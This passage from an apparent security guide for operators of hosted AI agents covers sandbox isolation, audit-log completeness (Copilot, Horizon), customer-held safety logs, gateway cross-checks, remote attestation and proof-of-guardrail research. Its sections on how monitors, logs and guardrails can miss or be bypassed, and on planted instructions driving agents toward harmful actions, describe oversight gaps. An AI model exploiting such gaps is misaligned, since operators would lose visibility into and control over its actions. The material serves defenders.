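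An operator should therefore ask which of the vendor's services the sandbox can contact, what those services receive, and which employees can read it. For some operators, the vendor's published terms will settle the matter before they need to ask. Anthropic lists its cloud sandboxes as ineligible for zero data retention, an arrangement under which a vendor does not keep customers' content. It keeps session transcripts until the customer deletes them. It also lists Managed Agents as ineligible for work covered by HIPAA, the US health privacy law, so a US clinic that wants to give an agent patient records can rule out Managed Agents on that basis alone.

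### Running the sandbox on the operator's own machines

An operator that does not like these answers can run the sandbox itself and leave the agent loop with Anthropic. Anthropic introduced this option in May 2026 in *New in Claude Managed Agents*. Its documentation, including its division of duties, shows how each barrier changes under this arrangement.

| Isolated from | What the operator takes on | What stays with Anthropic |
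|---|---|---|
| Other customers | Separating its own users and sessions from each other | Separating customers' sessions and work queues |
| The host machine | Securing and patching the machine and the sandbox image | Nothing inside the sandbox |
| The internet | Firewall rules for the sandbox | The web search and web fetch tools, which run on Anthropic's servers |
| Credentials | Protecting the key that connects its machines to Anthropic | Checking that key on every request |
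| The vendor's staff and services | Keeping or deleting session content on its own machines | The model, the agent loop and the agent's stored memory |

An operator that moves to a self-hosted sandbox to tighten control could give the agent wider web access than before. The network limits that cover web search and web fetch on the hosted service do not apply to a self-hosted environment, and the operator's firewall cannot block those requests because they leave from Anthropic's servers. To restrict them, the operator has to set a separate list of permitted sites on each tool.

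Anthropic's announcement also says that files and repositories "don't leave" the customer's network. This is a fair description of where the files are stored, but the model has to receive a file's contents to work on it, so whatever the agent reads still goes to Anthropic as text. If the agent opens one page of a contract, Anthropic receives that page but not the rest of the archive. Self-hosting therefore reduces how much the vendor sees, and Anthropic exempts self-hosted agents from its rule against zero data retention, though not from its HIPAA exclusion.

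The largest new risk comes from where the sandbox runs. If code breaks out of a hosted sandbox, it reaches Anthropic's machine, and Anthropic has to deal with the risk of a leak between customers. When the sandbox runs on the operator's office network, escaped code may be able to reach the operator's own systems, such as the payroll database, which for many companies would be worse.

The operator also has a new secret to protect, the service key its machines use to collect work from Anthropic and send back results. Someone who stole the key could do the same. Anthropic can notice unusual use but says it cannot know that a key has leaked. A canceled key stops working at the next request, so the damage depends mostly on how quickly the operator notices the theft.

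Smaller jobs are easy to forget. If the program that runs the sandbox crashes before cleaning up, it can leave a copy of the agent's memory on the disk, where a later session might find it. If the operator marks a memory store read-only, Anthropic's copy is safe from changes, but commands in the sandbox can still alter the local copy, which the agent may then read.

### When self-hosting makes an operator less safe

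AWS customers who took more control could end up less safe. After BeyondTrust's article, a security specialist quoted in Infosecurity Magazine urged companies to move critical work from Sandbox mode to VPC mode immediately. AWS's statement said VPC mode provided "complete network isolation". But when Gębala tested it on 26 April, VPC mode still let DNS queries out unless the operator had also set up a DNS firewall, a separate AWS product. By then AWS had closed the gap in Sandbox mode. An operator that switched to VPC mode in March without setting up the firewall therefore had a leakier network by late April than one that had stayed in Sandbox mode.

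AWS's automatic check, *bedrockagentcore-codeinterpreter-networkmode-check*, would not have caught the mistake. It marks an interpreter as non-compliant if the interpreter uses Public or Sandbox mode. It checks only the mode, so an interpreter in VPC mode passes with or without the firewall.

Copying a vendor's settings can be unsafe too. Pluto Security found that the agent in Anthropic's hosted sandbox runs as root, the account with full control of the system, and that a standard Linux filter on system calls is off. Neither worried the researchers, because gVisor was the real barrier. An operator that used the same settings in an ordinary container would not have that protection. Anthropic tells self-hosting customers to run the agent under a limited account and to make the system files read-only.

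A security team is probably too weak to self-host if it cannot say who would patch the sandbox machine on a Saturday, which outside hosts that machine can reach today, and how it would find out about a stolen service key. Such a team would usually be safer on the hosted service, where Anthropic's engineers do work that nobody on the team would take over, with limited networking, no secrets in the sandbox and a GitHub token that works on only one repository. A company that already runs untrusted code every day, with staff on call and a firewall that blocks outgoing traffic by default, has much less to learn and more to gain from self-hosting.

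Some operators consider self-hosting only because their agent needs an internal database. Anthropic offers them a narrower solution called MCP tunnels. The operator installs a small gateway that makes one outgoing connection, and the agent can then use the internal service without exposing it to the public internet. In May the feature was still a research preview that customers had to request.

An operator can also rent the sandbox from a specialist. Anthropic supports Cloudflare, Daytona, Modal and Vercel, which handle the machines and the isolation between them. Vercel's firewall adds credentials to requests as they leave, so the agent never holds them, and Cloudflare lets the operator record or block outgoing requests. The operator then needs to read the second company's sandbox promise as closely as the first.

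## Logging: who holds the record and whether it is complete

An operator that rents its sandbox from a specialist such as Cloudflare can record the requests that leave the sandbox. But to see the whole task in order, including the agent's instructions and its calls to services outside the sandbox, the operator has to read the session log, which Anthropic's harness writes and Anthropic stores. If the operator learns that one of its files has turned up on a stranger's server, how much the log helps depends on four properties.

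- **Completeness:** whether the log contains every event it is supposed to contain.
- **Resistance to alteration:** whether anyone can change or delete an entry without leaving a trace.
- **Custody:** who stores the log and controls access to it.
- **Timely access:** whether the operator can read the log soon enough to act on it.

A log can be strong on one of these properties and useless on another. A complete log that arrives three days late won't help an operator cancel a stolen token in time. A vendor that advertises an "immutable" log has promised only that the log resists alteration.

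### A log that nobody can alter, with an event missing

Suppose an agent reads a bug report, uploads a configuration file to an outside server and pushes a branch, but the harness has a fault and never records uploads.

The vendor protects the log with a hash function, which turns any text into a short fingerprint that changes completely if anyone edits the text. Each entry carries a seal, which the harness computes from the entry's content and the seal before it:

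*seal of entry n = hash(seal of entry n − 1, content of entry n)*

| Entry | Content | Seal (shortened) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read bug report 212 | a41f |
| 2 | Pushed branch fix-212 | 7c09, computed from a41f and the push |

If someone edits entry 1, its seal changes and entry 2 no longer matches. But if an upload was never logged, an auditor who recomputes both seals will find them correct and can truthfully report that nobody has tampered with the log, even though the upload is missing from it.

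Seals also offer little protection against a party that controls the whole log, since it can rewrite every entry and recompute the seals. The operator can guard against this by saving the newest seal on its own machines every hour. With SHA-256, a common hash function, each seal is only 64 characters long. If the vendor later changes any entry made before a seal was saved, the recomputed seal won't match the saved one. This gives the operator good evidence of whether those entries were altered, without having to store the log, but it reveals nothing about the upload.

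### What Copilot's customers could find out

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an AI assistant that reads a company's documents and email to answer employees' questions. In 2025 it could, under some conditions, summarise a file for a user without the audit log naming that file. Microsoft's documentation describes the relevant log field as holding references to "all resources" that Copilot accessed.

Zack Korman, the chief technology officer of a software startup, reported the fault in early July. According to heise online's *AI assistant*, Microsoft began reproducing the problem within days, announced a fix for 17 August, and told Korman on 14 August that it did not plan to inform customers. It also declined to issue a CVE, the public identifier that security teams use to track a flaw. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1218* likewise records that Microsoft reportedly chose not to notify customers.

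So a customer that relied on Microsoft for news would not have learned about the flaw. Korman published his own account on 19 August. Michael Bargury, the founder of an AI startup, had already told the Black Hat security conference about errors in the same kind of logging, so attackers had a public hint for twelve months before the fix.

After Korman's article, customers knew that the fault had existed, but not whether anyone had exploited it in their company. According to heise online, the affected accesses produced an empty log entry. A customer could therefore list every Copilot conversation with no file attached, but the list would include many ordinary conversations and would not distinguish them from the ones that hid an access. The AI Incident Database instead describes accesses with no log entry at all, which would have given customers even less evidence.

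Other traces may have existed outside the audit log. Office 365 IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* reports a test in which the repaired log named the files. It also notes that Microsoft keeps records of Copilot interactions in users' mailboxes and offers a programming interface to retrieve them. A customer that still had the old interactions could perhaps have compared Copilot's answers with its own documents to identify the files behind some of the blank entries. This would have been slow, and few customers had any reason to try.

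Microsoft told Korman that it does not generally issue CVEs for cloud flaws that customers do not need to fix themselves. When he pointed out that it had promised otherwise in 2024, it answered that the promise covered "critical" flaws and that it had rated this one only "important". Although customers had nothing to install, a company that had cleared an employee in June because the log showed no access to the payroll file should have reopened the case. Only Microsoft could have told every such company that its evidence was weaker than it looked.

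### Horizon and the subpostmasters

The British Post Office relied on a supplier's records for much longer, with far worse results. From 1999, Fujitsu supplied and ran Horizon, the accounting system in Post Office branches. Subpostmasters, the mostly self-employed people who ran the branches, had to cover shortfalls that Horizon showed, and the Post Office prosecuted many of them for theft or false accounting. According to the first volume of the public inquiry's report, published in July 2025, about 1,000 people were convicted across the UK during those years.

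The Post Office was like an operator, and Fujitsu was the vendor. The subpostmasters were like the operator's staff or customers, and they could not properly inspect the record of their own conduct.

More than 500 subpostmasters sued the Post Office, which had denied for years that anyone could remotely change a branch's accounts in Horizon. In December 2019, Mr Justice Fraser found in *Bates v Post Office* that Fujitsu staff could insert, edit or delete data in those accounts without the subpostmaster knowing. In the older version of Horizon, some of the transactions they inserted would have looked as if the branch had entered them.

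Fujitsu also held the full audit data. The Post Office had to request extracts, and its contract limited how many it could get each year without paying more. Subpostmasters could not request extracts at all, and Fraser concluded that they could not trace the cause of a shortfall without the Post Office's cooperation. Fujitsu kept an internal log of known errors too, which would have helped a subpostmaster who suspected a fault, but the Post Office resisted disclosing it even during the lawsuit.

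Fujitsu's staff supplied the audit data and also signed court statements vouching for it. Fraser found that they had used shared wording in these statements, which one witness had tried to hide from him. He was worried enough about what Fujitsu employees had told earlier courts to send the papers to the Director of Public Prosecutions. Williams later concluded that Post Office employees, some of them senior, knew or should have known that the older system could make errors, while the Post Office kept insisting that its data was accurate.

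One incident in the judgment shows that a log can be wrong even when no entries are missing or altered. In October 2015 the subpostmistress at Dalmellington in Scotland tried to record £8,000 in cash that she was moving to a smaller branch. The screen did not respond properly, she pressed the key again, and Horizon recorded the delivery four times, which made the accounts look £24,000 short. Fujitsu then searched its records and found 112 such duplicates over five years, most of them corrected at the time. The log contained an unaltered entry for every keypress, but the money in the pouch showed that three of the deliveries had never happened.

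The comparison with hosted agents has limits. Horizon recorded debts, so an error in it immediately cost a subpostmaster money, while an error in a session log may harm nobody until someone relies on it. The Post Office also had its own reasons to defend the figures, since it was collecting the shortfalls. But an operator can do the same on a smaller scale if it uses a vendor's log to accuse an employee of misusing an agent. It should give that employee the full log and the chance, which the subpostmasters lacked, to compare it with any other record.

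### Two schemes that put records in the customer's hands

Anthropic and OpenAI have each designed a way for customers to hold some records themselves, for privacy reasons. In June 2026 Anthropic began keeping prompts and responses from its Fable and Mythos models for 30 days, because an attacker can spread an operation across many requests that each look harmless. Banks, hospitals and law firms found this retention hard to accept.

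Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, from September, set out the alternative, usually shortened to EFS. It works roughly like this.

1. The operator's own program sends a request to Claude and gets a reply as usual.
2. The service moves the prompt and the reply into the operator's cloud storage, at Amazon or Google, and deletes its temporary copy. Exame's *Empresas poderão usar o Claude sem deixar dados com a Anthropic* (2026) adds that these records can include the model's reasoning.
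3. The operator's keys encrypt the records, and the operator sets the access rules. It has to keep the records for 30 days.
4. Anthropic's detection software reads them in occasional 15-minute scans, according to Metz, in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*. It looks for patterns across requests, such as stolen credentials, attempts to build cyber weapons, or an agent breaking into systems its user never mentioned.
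5. If it finds one, it creates a Safety Case for the operator's security team. Anthropic gets an alert as well, but cannot open the records.

Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026) reports that on Amazon Bedrock, and where Google manages the deployment, the cloud company runs the detection itself and the data never leaves its environment.

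A Safety Case contains no prompts or replies. Abdullahi reports in *Anthropic's Claude Misuse Beta* that it lists a category of harm, a case status and the identifiers of the flagged transcripts. The customer's team then reviews those transcripts and reports back to Anthropic. Exame, citing Anthropic's documentation, reports that the stored records are in a protected format that the customer's staff cannot read directly. Both accounts can be true if Anthropic provides a way to open a flagged record, or if the operator keeps its own readable copy of every conversation. An operator needs to find out which applies before its first alert, because its team could otherwise receive a list of transcript identifiers without being able to read the transcripts.

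In August, OpenAI previewed its version, Private Safety Processing, in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). The content stays either on storage the customer controls or on OpenAI's machines, encrypted under keys the customer controls. OpenAI's automated systems look for patterns across related requests. The customer receives the full alert, while OpenAI receives only the alert's category and severity, which it can use to decide whether to act against the account. To appeal, the customer may send OpenAI the underlying content.

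| | Anthropic's EFS | OpenAI's Private Safety Processing |
|---|---|---|
| Where the content sits | The operator's cloud storage | The operator's storage, or OpenAI's |
| Who holds the keys | The operator | The operator, in the August design |
| Who runs detection | Anthropic, or the cloud company on its own platform | OpenAI |
| What the operator receives | A Safety Case | The full alert |
| What the vendor receives | An alert and metadata | Category and severity |
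| Status in late November 2026 | Public beta since 23 November, for eligible organisations | A documented option for customers that OpenAI approves |
| Hosted agents | Not automatically covered | Agents endpoint excluded |

In August, OpenAI planned to start rolling out its scheme in September. By late November, the company's documentation described the customer-storage version in the present tense and listed requirements for using it. Some customers can presumably get it, but the documentation does not show how many have.

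Under that documentation, OpenAI can also withdraw zero data retention for a particular model after notifying the customer in writing. It can then keep the customer's content on its own infrastructure. That content is either encrypted and closed to human review except where the law requires it or, in cases of severe risk, open to human review when a classifier flags it. An operator that has told its clients it holds all the records should check that its contract with them allows for such a notice.

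The last row of the table matters most to anyone renting a hosted agent. Exame reports that EFS covers requests sent through the Messages API, the usual way for programs to call Claude, but does not automatically extend to Managed Agents sessions. OpenAI's documentation lists its agents endpoint as ineligible for both zero data retention and the encrypted alternative, and OpenAI keeps the endpoint's data until the customer deletes it. An operator who signs up for either scheme after reading the announcements could therefore find that its hosted agent's session log is still stored in the same place as before.

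### What changes when the customer holds the log

Where the schemes apply, they improve custody of the records. The vendor cannot lose them in a breach of its own storage, and the operator still has them if it falls out with the vendor.

A record is harder to alter once it arrives, because the vendor would then need the operator's permission to change it, provided the operator configures the storage to accept new records without letting anyone overwrite old ones. Anthropic's *What are customer-managed encryption keys (CMEK)?* explains that when a customer supplies its own encryption key, the cloud company's audit log records each operation that Anthropic performs with it. If EFS works the same way, the operator can also see when the scanning software opened its records, using a log that Anthropic does not write.

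The schemes keep the vendor's employees from reading the content, but software still has to decrypt it for scanning. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* made this point in September, when neither company had published an independent audit of its design. Customer custody therefore limits who can read the records, but the customer still has to trust the vendor's code.

Timely access improves less than it seems to. The records reach the operator's storage automatically, but staff who cannot read the format still depend on the vendor's tools. Alerts come only after a scan, and only for the kinds of harm the vendor looks for, such as cyberattacks. If an agent overwrites the wrong customer's invoice, that probably won't resemble a cyberattack, so it may not trigger an alert. Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst quoted in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), describes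 OpenAI's scheme as a way to detect abuse. He says it is not a forensic record for the enterprise and that OpenAI has never claimed it was. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that the customer's security team now has to handle the alerts.

Storing the logs with the customer does little to make them more complete, because the vendor's software still determines what goes into each record. If Microsoft had delivered Copilot's audit records straight to each customer's storage, protected by the customer's own keys, the same entries would still have been blank.

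An operator can make one limited check for missing records if its own program calls the model, because it then knows how many requests it sent. If it sent 10,000 on Monday and Monday's folder holds 9,990 records, it can tell that ten are missing even if it can't read any of the records. But with a hosted agent, the vendor's harness calls the model, so the operator has no count of its own to compare.

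An operator can still keep its own copy of a hosted agent's log by saving each event to its own storage as it appears, but it should check that the export includes the conversation. Anthropic's Compliance API, which feeds activity into customers' security tools, does not supply prompts or model responses for the Claude Platform, so an operator relying on it alone would have a record of administrative activity but not of the agent's work. Customers in the November private beta who run the harness themselves can also inspect the machines where the log is written, though the program that writes it is still Anthropic's.

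### A second record at the operator's own door

To check whether the vendor's log is complete, the operator needs a record made without the vendor's software. The best place to make one is where the agent's requests enter the operator's own systems.

Suppose an agent answers customer complaints using the operator's ticket system and customer database. The operator puts a small program called a gateway in front of both, and every request from the agent has to pass through it. The gateway logs the time, the session, the action, the record involved and the size of the reply, and then forwards the request.

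A few choices decide how useful this is:

- **A separate token for each session.** The gateway can then tell sessions apart without trusting a label that the agent or the harness supplies.
- **Writing the entry before forwarding the request.** If the gateway crashes halfway, the operator has an entry for something that may not have happened, which is easier to investigate than an action with no entry.
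- **Refusing requests when the log is full or unreachable.** Otherwise an attacker could fill the log and then work unrecorded. The price is that a fault in the log also stops the agent.
- **Storage that the agent's tokens cannot reach.** An agent that can edit the ticket system should have no way to edit the record of its edits.

The gateway should record which customer file the agent opened but not the file's contents, because copying them into the log would give the operator another store of sensitive data to protect.

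Each evening the operator matches the gateway's entries against the vendor's session log. Five minutes of an invented session might look like this.

| Time | Vendor's session log | Operator's gateway | What to make of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:02 | Read ticket 118 | Read ticket 118 | They agree |
| 10:03 | Ran a script | Read customers 4471 to 4520, one at a time | The vendor's log has the command but not its 50 effects |
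| 10:04 | No entry | Read customer 9032 | The vendor's log missed a request, or someone else has the token |
| 10:05 | Updated ticket 118 | No entry | The request failed on the way, went around the gateway, or never happened |
| 10:06 | Fetched an outside web page | No entry | Normal, because this traffic never reaches the operator |

The operator should deal with the 10:04 request first. A thief using the session's token from another machine would produce exactly this pattern, so the operator should cancel the token immediately and then ask the vendor whether its harness made the request. If the vendor says yes, its log is incomplete, and if it says no, the token was probably stolen.

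The 10:05 entry may record something that never happened, which is the Horizon problem on a small scale. The operator can find out by checking ticket 118.

After some weeks, the operator can measure how complete the vendor's log is. If the gateway recorded 1,000 requests and the session log contains 985 of them, the log was 98.5% complete for requests of that kind. That figure may not hold for other events, because logging faults are rarely random. Copilot's log could have been close to 100% complete for ordinary questions while failing on the ones someone would choose to hide an access.

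For that reason the operator should also test the log for gaps. It can ask the agent to open 300 known files, phrasing each request differently, and check that the session log names every file. If none is missing, then by the rule for clean test runs, the miss rate for requests phrased like those is plausibly at most about 1%. A Copilot customer that had run this test with enough variety might have found the fault before Korman did.

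The second record also makes a shared failure less likely, because a bad configuration at the vendor cannot also leave the gateway's log empty. But if the operator hosts the gateway with the same vendor, or builds its log by copying the vendor's events, the two records are not independent and will match even when both are wrong.

### What the second record cannot see

In the sealed log example, the gateway would not have recorded the upload, because the file never passed through the operator's systems on its way out. It would have recorded the agent opening the file, which narrows the search afterwards but does not prove that the file left.

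The operator's gateway log also doesn't record why the agent acted. It would show that the agent read 50 customer files at 10:03, but not whether an employee had asked it to, hidden text in ticket 118 had told it to, or it was looking for a way around an obstacle. The instructions and the agent's intermediate steps are in the vendor's log, so the operator needs both logs even when it trusts its own more.

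If an agent works entirely with other companies' services, the gateway has nothing to record. The operator then has to use those companies' logs, such as GitHub's history of pushes, and should check how long each company keeps them and whether the operator's plan includes access. If GitHub or a payment company deletes its logs after 90 days, the operator can't use them to investigate a leak discovered five months after it happened.

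The vendor's own conduct is also not visible at the gateway. Every request can look normal there even if a vendor employee reads the session log or the vendor runs a different version of the harness from the one it described.

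## Remote attestation: hardware proof in place of a promise

Remote attestation is a hardware-signed statement of which software is running on a distant machine. A customer can use it to compare that software with code the vendor has published, which might reveal a switched harness that the operator's gateway would miss.

### How a processor vouches for software

The statement comes from a trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected area of a processor that the rest of the machine cannot read or change. Even the host's administrators are not supposed to have access. The TEE identifies a program by its hash, the same kind of fingerprint that can seal a log. Altering the program changes the hash, so the alteration can be detected.

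Cohere, which sells language models to businesses, offers attestation on its Model Vault Encrypted hosting service. Cohere's *Remote Attestation* describes the process, which works roughly like this on machines with AMD processors.

1. Cohere publishes the code and the hashes that each version should produce. Anyone can rebuild the code and check that the hashes match.
2. When the machine starts, the hardware hashes the software as it loads, including the operating system's kernel and the program that runs the model. These hashes are called measurements.
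3. The protected area creates a pair of encryption keys. It keeps the private key and attaches the public one to the measurements.
4. A program on the customer's own machine sends a random number that it has never used before.
5. The protected area returns the measurements, the public key and an answer to that number, signed with a key rooted in the chip itself.
6. The customer's program checks the signature against AMD's certificates and the measurements against the published hashes. If everything matches, it encrypts the customer's request with the public key and sends it.

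Each step blocks a different trick by a dishonest host.

| What the host might try | What stops it |
|---|---|
| Run altered code | The hash differs from the published one |
| Imitate the protected hardware with ordinary software | The host can't produce a valid signature |
| Send old evidence from before it altered the code | The evidence doesn't answer the new random number |
| Read requests on their way in | Only the protected area has the private key |
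| Turn on debugging to look inside | The signed evidence shows that debugging is on |

Language models run mostly on graphics processors (GPUs), so Cohere's evidence also covers the GPU, which NVIDIA vouches for. On machines with Intel processors, Intel checks the evidence and issues a token valid for a few minutes.

### Proof that a guardrail checked one response

Most vendors would probably refuse to publish a whole harness. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to prove that one published guardrail ran while keeping the rest of the agent secret. A guardrail is a program that checks an agent's inputs, actions or replies and blocks those that break its rules.

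The developer puts an open-source guardrail inside a wrapper program, and everything that goes into or out of the agent has to pass through the wrapper. The TEE measures the wrapper as it loads. The developer then loads its private agent, which the TEE does not measure. When a user sends an input *x* and the agent produces a response *r*, the wrapper computes:

*d = hash(x, r)*

The TEE signs a document containing the wrapper's measurement and *d*. The user hashes the published wrapper and compares the result with the measurement, which would not match if the developer had removed the guardrail. The user then hashes the input and response and compares that result with *d*, which would not match if the developer had changed the response afterwards.

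Jin and colleagues built this for OpenClaw, an open-source agent, using AWS Nitro Enclaves, a type of TEE. They changed a line of the guardrail in 10 trials, a random byte of the signed document in 100, and the response in another 100. The checks caught every change, as any sound hash and signature should, so the trials mainly show that the researchers connected the parts correctly.

Their Telegram chat version leaves the input out of the hash. The proof therefore shows that the guardrail handled a reply, but not which question the reply answered. A dishonest developer could take a harmless "no" given to one question and present it as the answer to another.

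A user also has to run the check. In the paper's sample conversation, a user asks whether to put $20,000 of savings into a new crypto token. The agent says the proof contains "the exact response above", but the text inside the proof starts with different words. Hashing the message would presumably reveal the mismatch, but a user who saw only that a proof was attached would feel reassured for no good reason.

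Running inside the TEE made the guardrails and the agent 25% to 38% slower. In one test, the average time to generate a response rose from 2.05 to 2.83 seconds. The paper gives an average slowdown of 34%, which matches the average of the two content-safety measurements, but all four measurements it reports average 30%. Times varied widely between runs, so these figures are approximate. Producing a proof took another 0.1 seconds, and checking one took about 0.005 seconds.

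The cost rose much more, because the enclave has to hold the guardrail's whole software environment in memory and so needs a larger machine. That machine costs $0.192 an hour instead of $0.0104, or about $138 for 30 days of nonstop use instead of $7.50. The difference would hardly matter to a bank with one important agent, but it would matter to a company running thousands of small ones.

### A guardrail can run and still miss the problem

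Jin and colleagues warn against interpreting or advertising their proof as proof of safety. In their test, Llama Guard 3, a widely used content filter, caught only 54% of unsafe messages. Each message it missed could still have come with a valid proof that the filter had run.

Proof that the vendor ran the safety filter gives the operator more reason to trust an unblocked message. Suppose 80% of an agent's messages are safe. Llama Guard 3 passed 89% of safe messages and 46% of unsafe ones, so by Bayes' rule, a message it passes is about 89% likely to be safe. If the operator thinks there is an even chance that the vendor skipped the filter, an unblocked message is only 84% likely to be safe.

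| Share of unsafe messages the filter catches | Chance a message is safe if the filter may not have run | Chance a message is safe with proof that it ran |
|---|---|---|
| 54%, as in the test | 84% | 89% |
| 95%, an invented better filter | 88% | 99% |

Proof adds about 5 percentage points with the weak filter and 11 with the strong one, so an operator should find out how well a safeguard works before paying for proof that it runs.

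The paper lists two more limits. Because the guardrail is open source, a malicious developer can study it and craft instructions that get harmful replies past it. And if the wrapper has a flaw, the unmeasured agent might bypass the guardrail by running its own commands inside the enclave. To prevent this, the researchers suggest loading the private agent only as text instructions, not as executable code. But a coding agent has to run commands that the model writes, so it would need a separate sandbox for them.

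In these experiments, the measurement also doesn't cover the model, because OpenClaw sent its requests to GPT-5.1 over the internet. The published code shows which service the wrapper calls, and the user has to decide whether to trust that service.

Even a proof that covered the model would not make its behaviour predictable. A model can give different answers to the same input, so a credential that verifies what an agent is cannot guarantee what it will do, as *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) argues.

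A vendor could use the same design for the part of its harness that writes the session log. It could publish that part, keep the rest private, and let customers confirm that the published version was running. Reviewers could then check the code for events it fails to record. This would give operators some evidence about whether the log is complete, which they can't get from the log itself.

### Agents built from several companies' parts

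A hosted agent may combine a model, instructions and tools from three different companies, and a change to any of them can change what the agent does. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) presents Omega, a system designed to attest such combinations.

Omega runs inside a confidential virtual machine, whose memory the processor protects from the cloud company that hosts it. Each confidential machine takes about 18 seconds to start, so Omega puts many agents in one instead of giving each its own. A small monitor has the most privilege, the software that manages the agents has less, and the agents and the model have the least. A hijacked agent should therefore be unable to change the software that supervises it. The model runs on a GPU with similar protections.

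Omega takes one set of measurements for the parts that stay the same and stores the results, because measuring every part before every request would take too long. For each new request, it measures only the input, the user's rules and the output, then combines these measurements with the stored ones in one signed report. Bodea and colleagues call this differential attestation.

| Part | Time to attest |
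|---|---|
| Platform | 8.3 seconds |
| Model | 15.6 seconds |
| Agent | 1.6 seconds |
| Input and output of one request | About 0.2 seconds |

Attesting everything for each of 100 requests would take about 43 minutes in total. Reusing the stored measurements cuts that to about 46 seconds. Because the report covers the model, an operator could also use it to check whether the vendor had answered with a different model from the one the operator had tested.

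Agents took 7% longer per step on Omega than in ordinary virtual machines and 36% longer than in containers. These figures leave out the time spent on measurements. The prototype the researchers timed also lacked two of Omega's main protections, the hardware separation between privilege levels and the measured startup process. They estimate that the separation would add less than 0.1% to the running time.

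They also checked the attestation protocol with an automated prover, which confirmed that a valid report can come only from a genuine copy of Omega, provided that the hardware's own reports are correct.

Omega also enforces rules on each agent, such as which tools it can call and how often. In tests with planted instructions, agents attempted the harmful action about 98% of the time, and the rules blocked every attempt, though for one of the five kinds of attack this depended on a user refusing permission. But the researchers wrote both the attacks and the rules, and the tools were simulated, so the rules will probably do worse against attacks that nobody planned for.

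After the rules blocked an attack, the agent did not always return to its task. The best of three models made the correct tool call for 99% of requests without planted instructions, 71% with them, and 81% when the rules were also in force. Attestation can prove which rules were in force, but the operator still has to write good ones.

### Who the operator still has to trust

To trust the signature, the operator must also trust the companies that made the hardware. With Cohere's service, those are AMD or Intel for the processor and NVIDIA for the GPU. If one of them made a faulty chip or lost control of its signing keys, false evidence could pass every check.

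*NitroTPM Attestation Document contents* explains that the document is signed by AWS's Nitro Hypervisor, the software that runs its virtual machines. The entries for the first startup code, which AWS controls, always show the same values so that AWS can update that code safely, which means a customer can't detect a change to it. An operator whose agents are hosted by a small vendor on rented AWS machines at least gets a signature from a company other than the vendor. If AWS is also the vendor, it is vouching for itself, though a signed measurement is much more specific than a sentence on a web page.

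Somebody also has to read the code, because a matching hash shows only that the machine loaded the published program, including any mistakes in it. An operator without the staff to review the code relies on whoever did, and each update needs another review. Cohere also supplies the program that checks its service's evidence on the customer's side, so a reviewer should read that too.

The operator also has to trust anyone with physical access to the machine. Researchers have published attacks on this kind of hardware, including some that require handling the machine. Bodea and colleagues say Omega does not defend against physical attacks, or against side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from clues such as timing. The people who can open a server are usually data-centre staff employed by the vendor or its cloud company, so attestation cannot fully replace trust in those companies.

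According to AWS's *Attestable AMIs*, measurements reflect the machine's state when it starts. An attacker who later takes over a correct program, perhaps through a flaw the reviewers missed, might not change the measurement.

### What customers can attest today

Cohere offers customers a working check of the servers that run the model, but its documentation does not describe one for an agent's harness or sandbox. An operator that builds an agent on Cohere's service can verify where its prompts go, but needs other evidence about the program that acts on the model's answers.

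AWS sells both attestation and hosted agents, but does not clearly offer them together. In September 2025, it introduced attestation for EC2, its ordinary rented virtual machines (AWS, 2025). To use it, a customer builds a machine image, a copy of everything the machine will load, and records the image's hash. In AgentCore, the hosted agent service, AWS runs the machines. A June 2026 copy of AWS's *Security best practices for AgentCore Runtime* does not mention attestation.

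AgentCore can also run agents on EC2 machines in the customer's own account, but AWS's *Security model and permissions for Runtime Instances* does not mention attestation either. AWS prepares and patches these machines, and InfoQ (2026) notes that customers don't have to manage the images directly. EC2 attestation, however, starts with an image that the customer built, so it is unclear whether customers can use it on these machines. The November 2026 entries in AWS's *Release notes for Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2026) include no attestation feature.

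In June 2025, Anthropic described a design that uses attestation to decide which Anthropic programs may use the keys to customers' encrypted data. The design could protect customers even if they never see the attestation evidence, but they would have to take Anthropic's word that it works. Anthropic's *Claude Managed Agents*, from the April 2026 launch, lists secure sandboxing and execution tracing as features but not attestation. Anthropic may have added it since, so an operator should ask.

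Smaller companies advertise more. Phala offers to run agents in TEEs and provide attestation of what they execute. OPAQUE (2025) promises to verify customer-hosted hardware before an agent starts on it, and AMD's *From Risk to Resilience* (2026) promotes OPAQUE's platform on AMD processors. These are sales claims, so an operator should ask for a sample of the evidence and try to verify it before signing up.

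Any vendor that offers attestation should be able to answer four questions:

- Which parts does the measurement cover: the model, the harness, the sandbox or the log writer?
- Where is the published code, and who outside the company has reviewed it?
- Who signs the evidence?
- Can the operator send its own random number and check the reply on its own machine?

If the vendor checks the evidence itself and shows the customer a green badge, the operator is still relying on the vendor's word.

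An operator that runs its own sandbox on EC2 can use attestation now, without help from the agent vendor. AWS customers can restrict the AWS key service to decrypting a secret only for a machine whose measurements match an approved image. The operator could protect the service key that connects its sandbox to Anthropic this way, and a machine started from an altered image could not get the key. But once an approved machine has decrypted the key, an attacker who breaks into that machine might still steal it.

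## Contracts, liability and legal duties

An operator that cannot get hardware proof can still ask the vendor for a written guarantee, but that guarantee may turn out to be false. For example, a vendor's documentation might state that the sandbox has no outside access, and the sandbox might then send one of the operator's files to a stranger's server. The operator's options when a guarantee is false depend on which document contains it.

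| What the vendor gave | What it is | What the operator can do about the leak |
|---|---|---|
| Description | A statement in the documentation about how the product works | Complain or leave, and perhaps sue under laws against misleading statements |
| Warranty | A promise in the contract that something is true | Claim its losses, up to any limit in the contract |
| Indemnity | A promise to pay if an outsider sues over a listed kind of harm | Pass on the outsider's claim, if leaks are on the list |
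| Service credit | Money off the bill for time when the service was down | Nothing, because the service was running |

### Which statements bind the vendor

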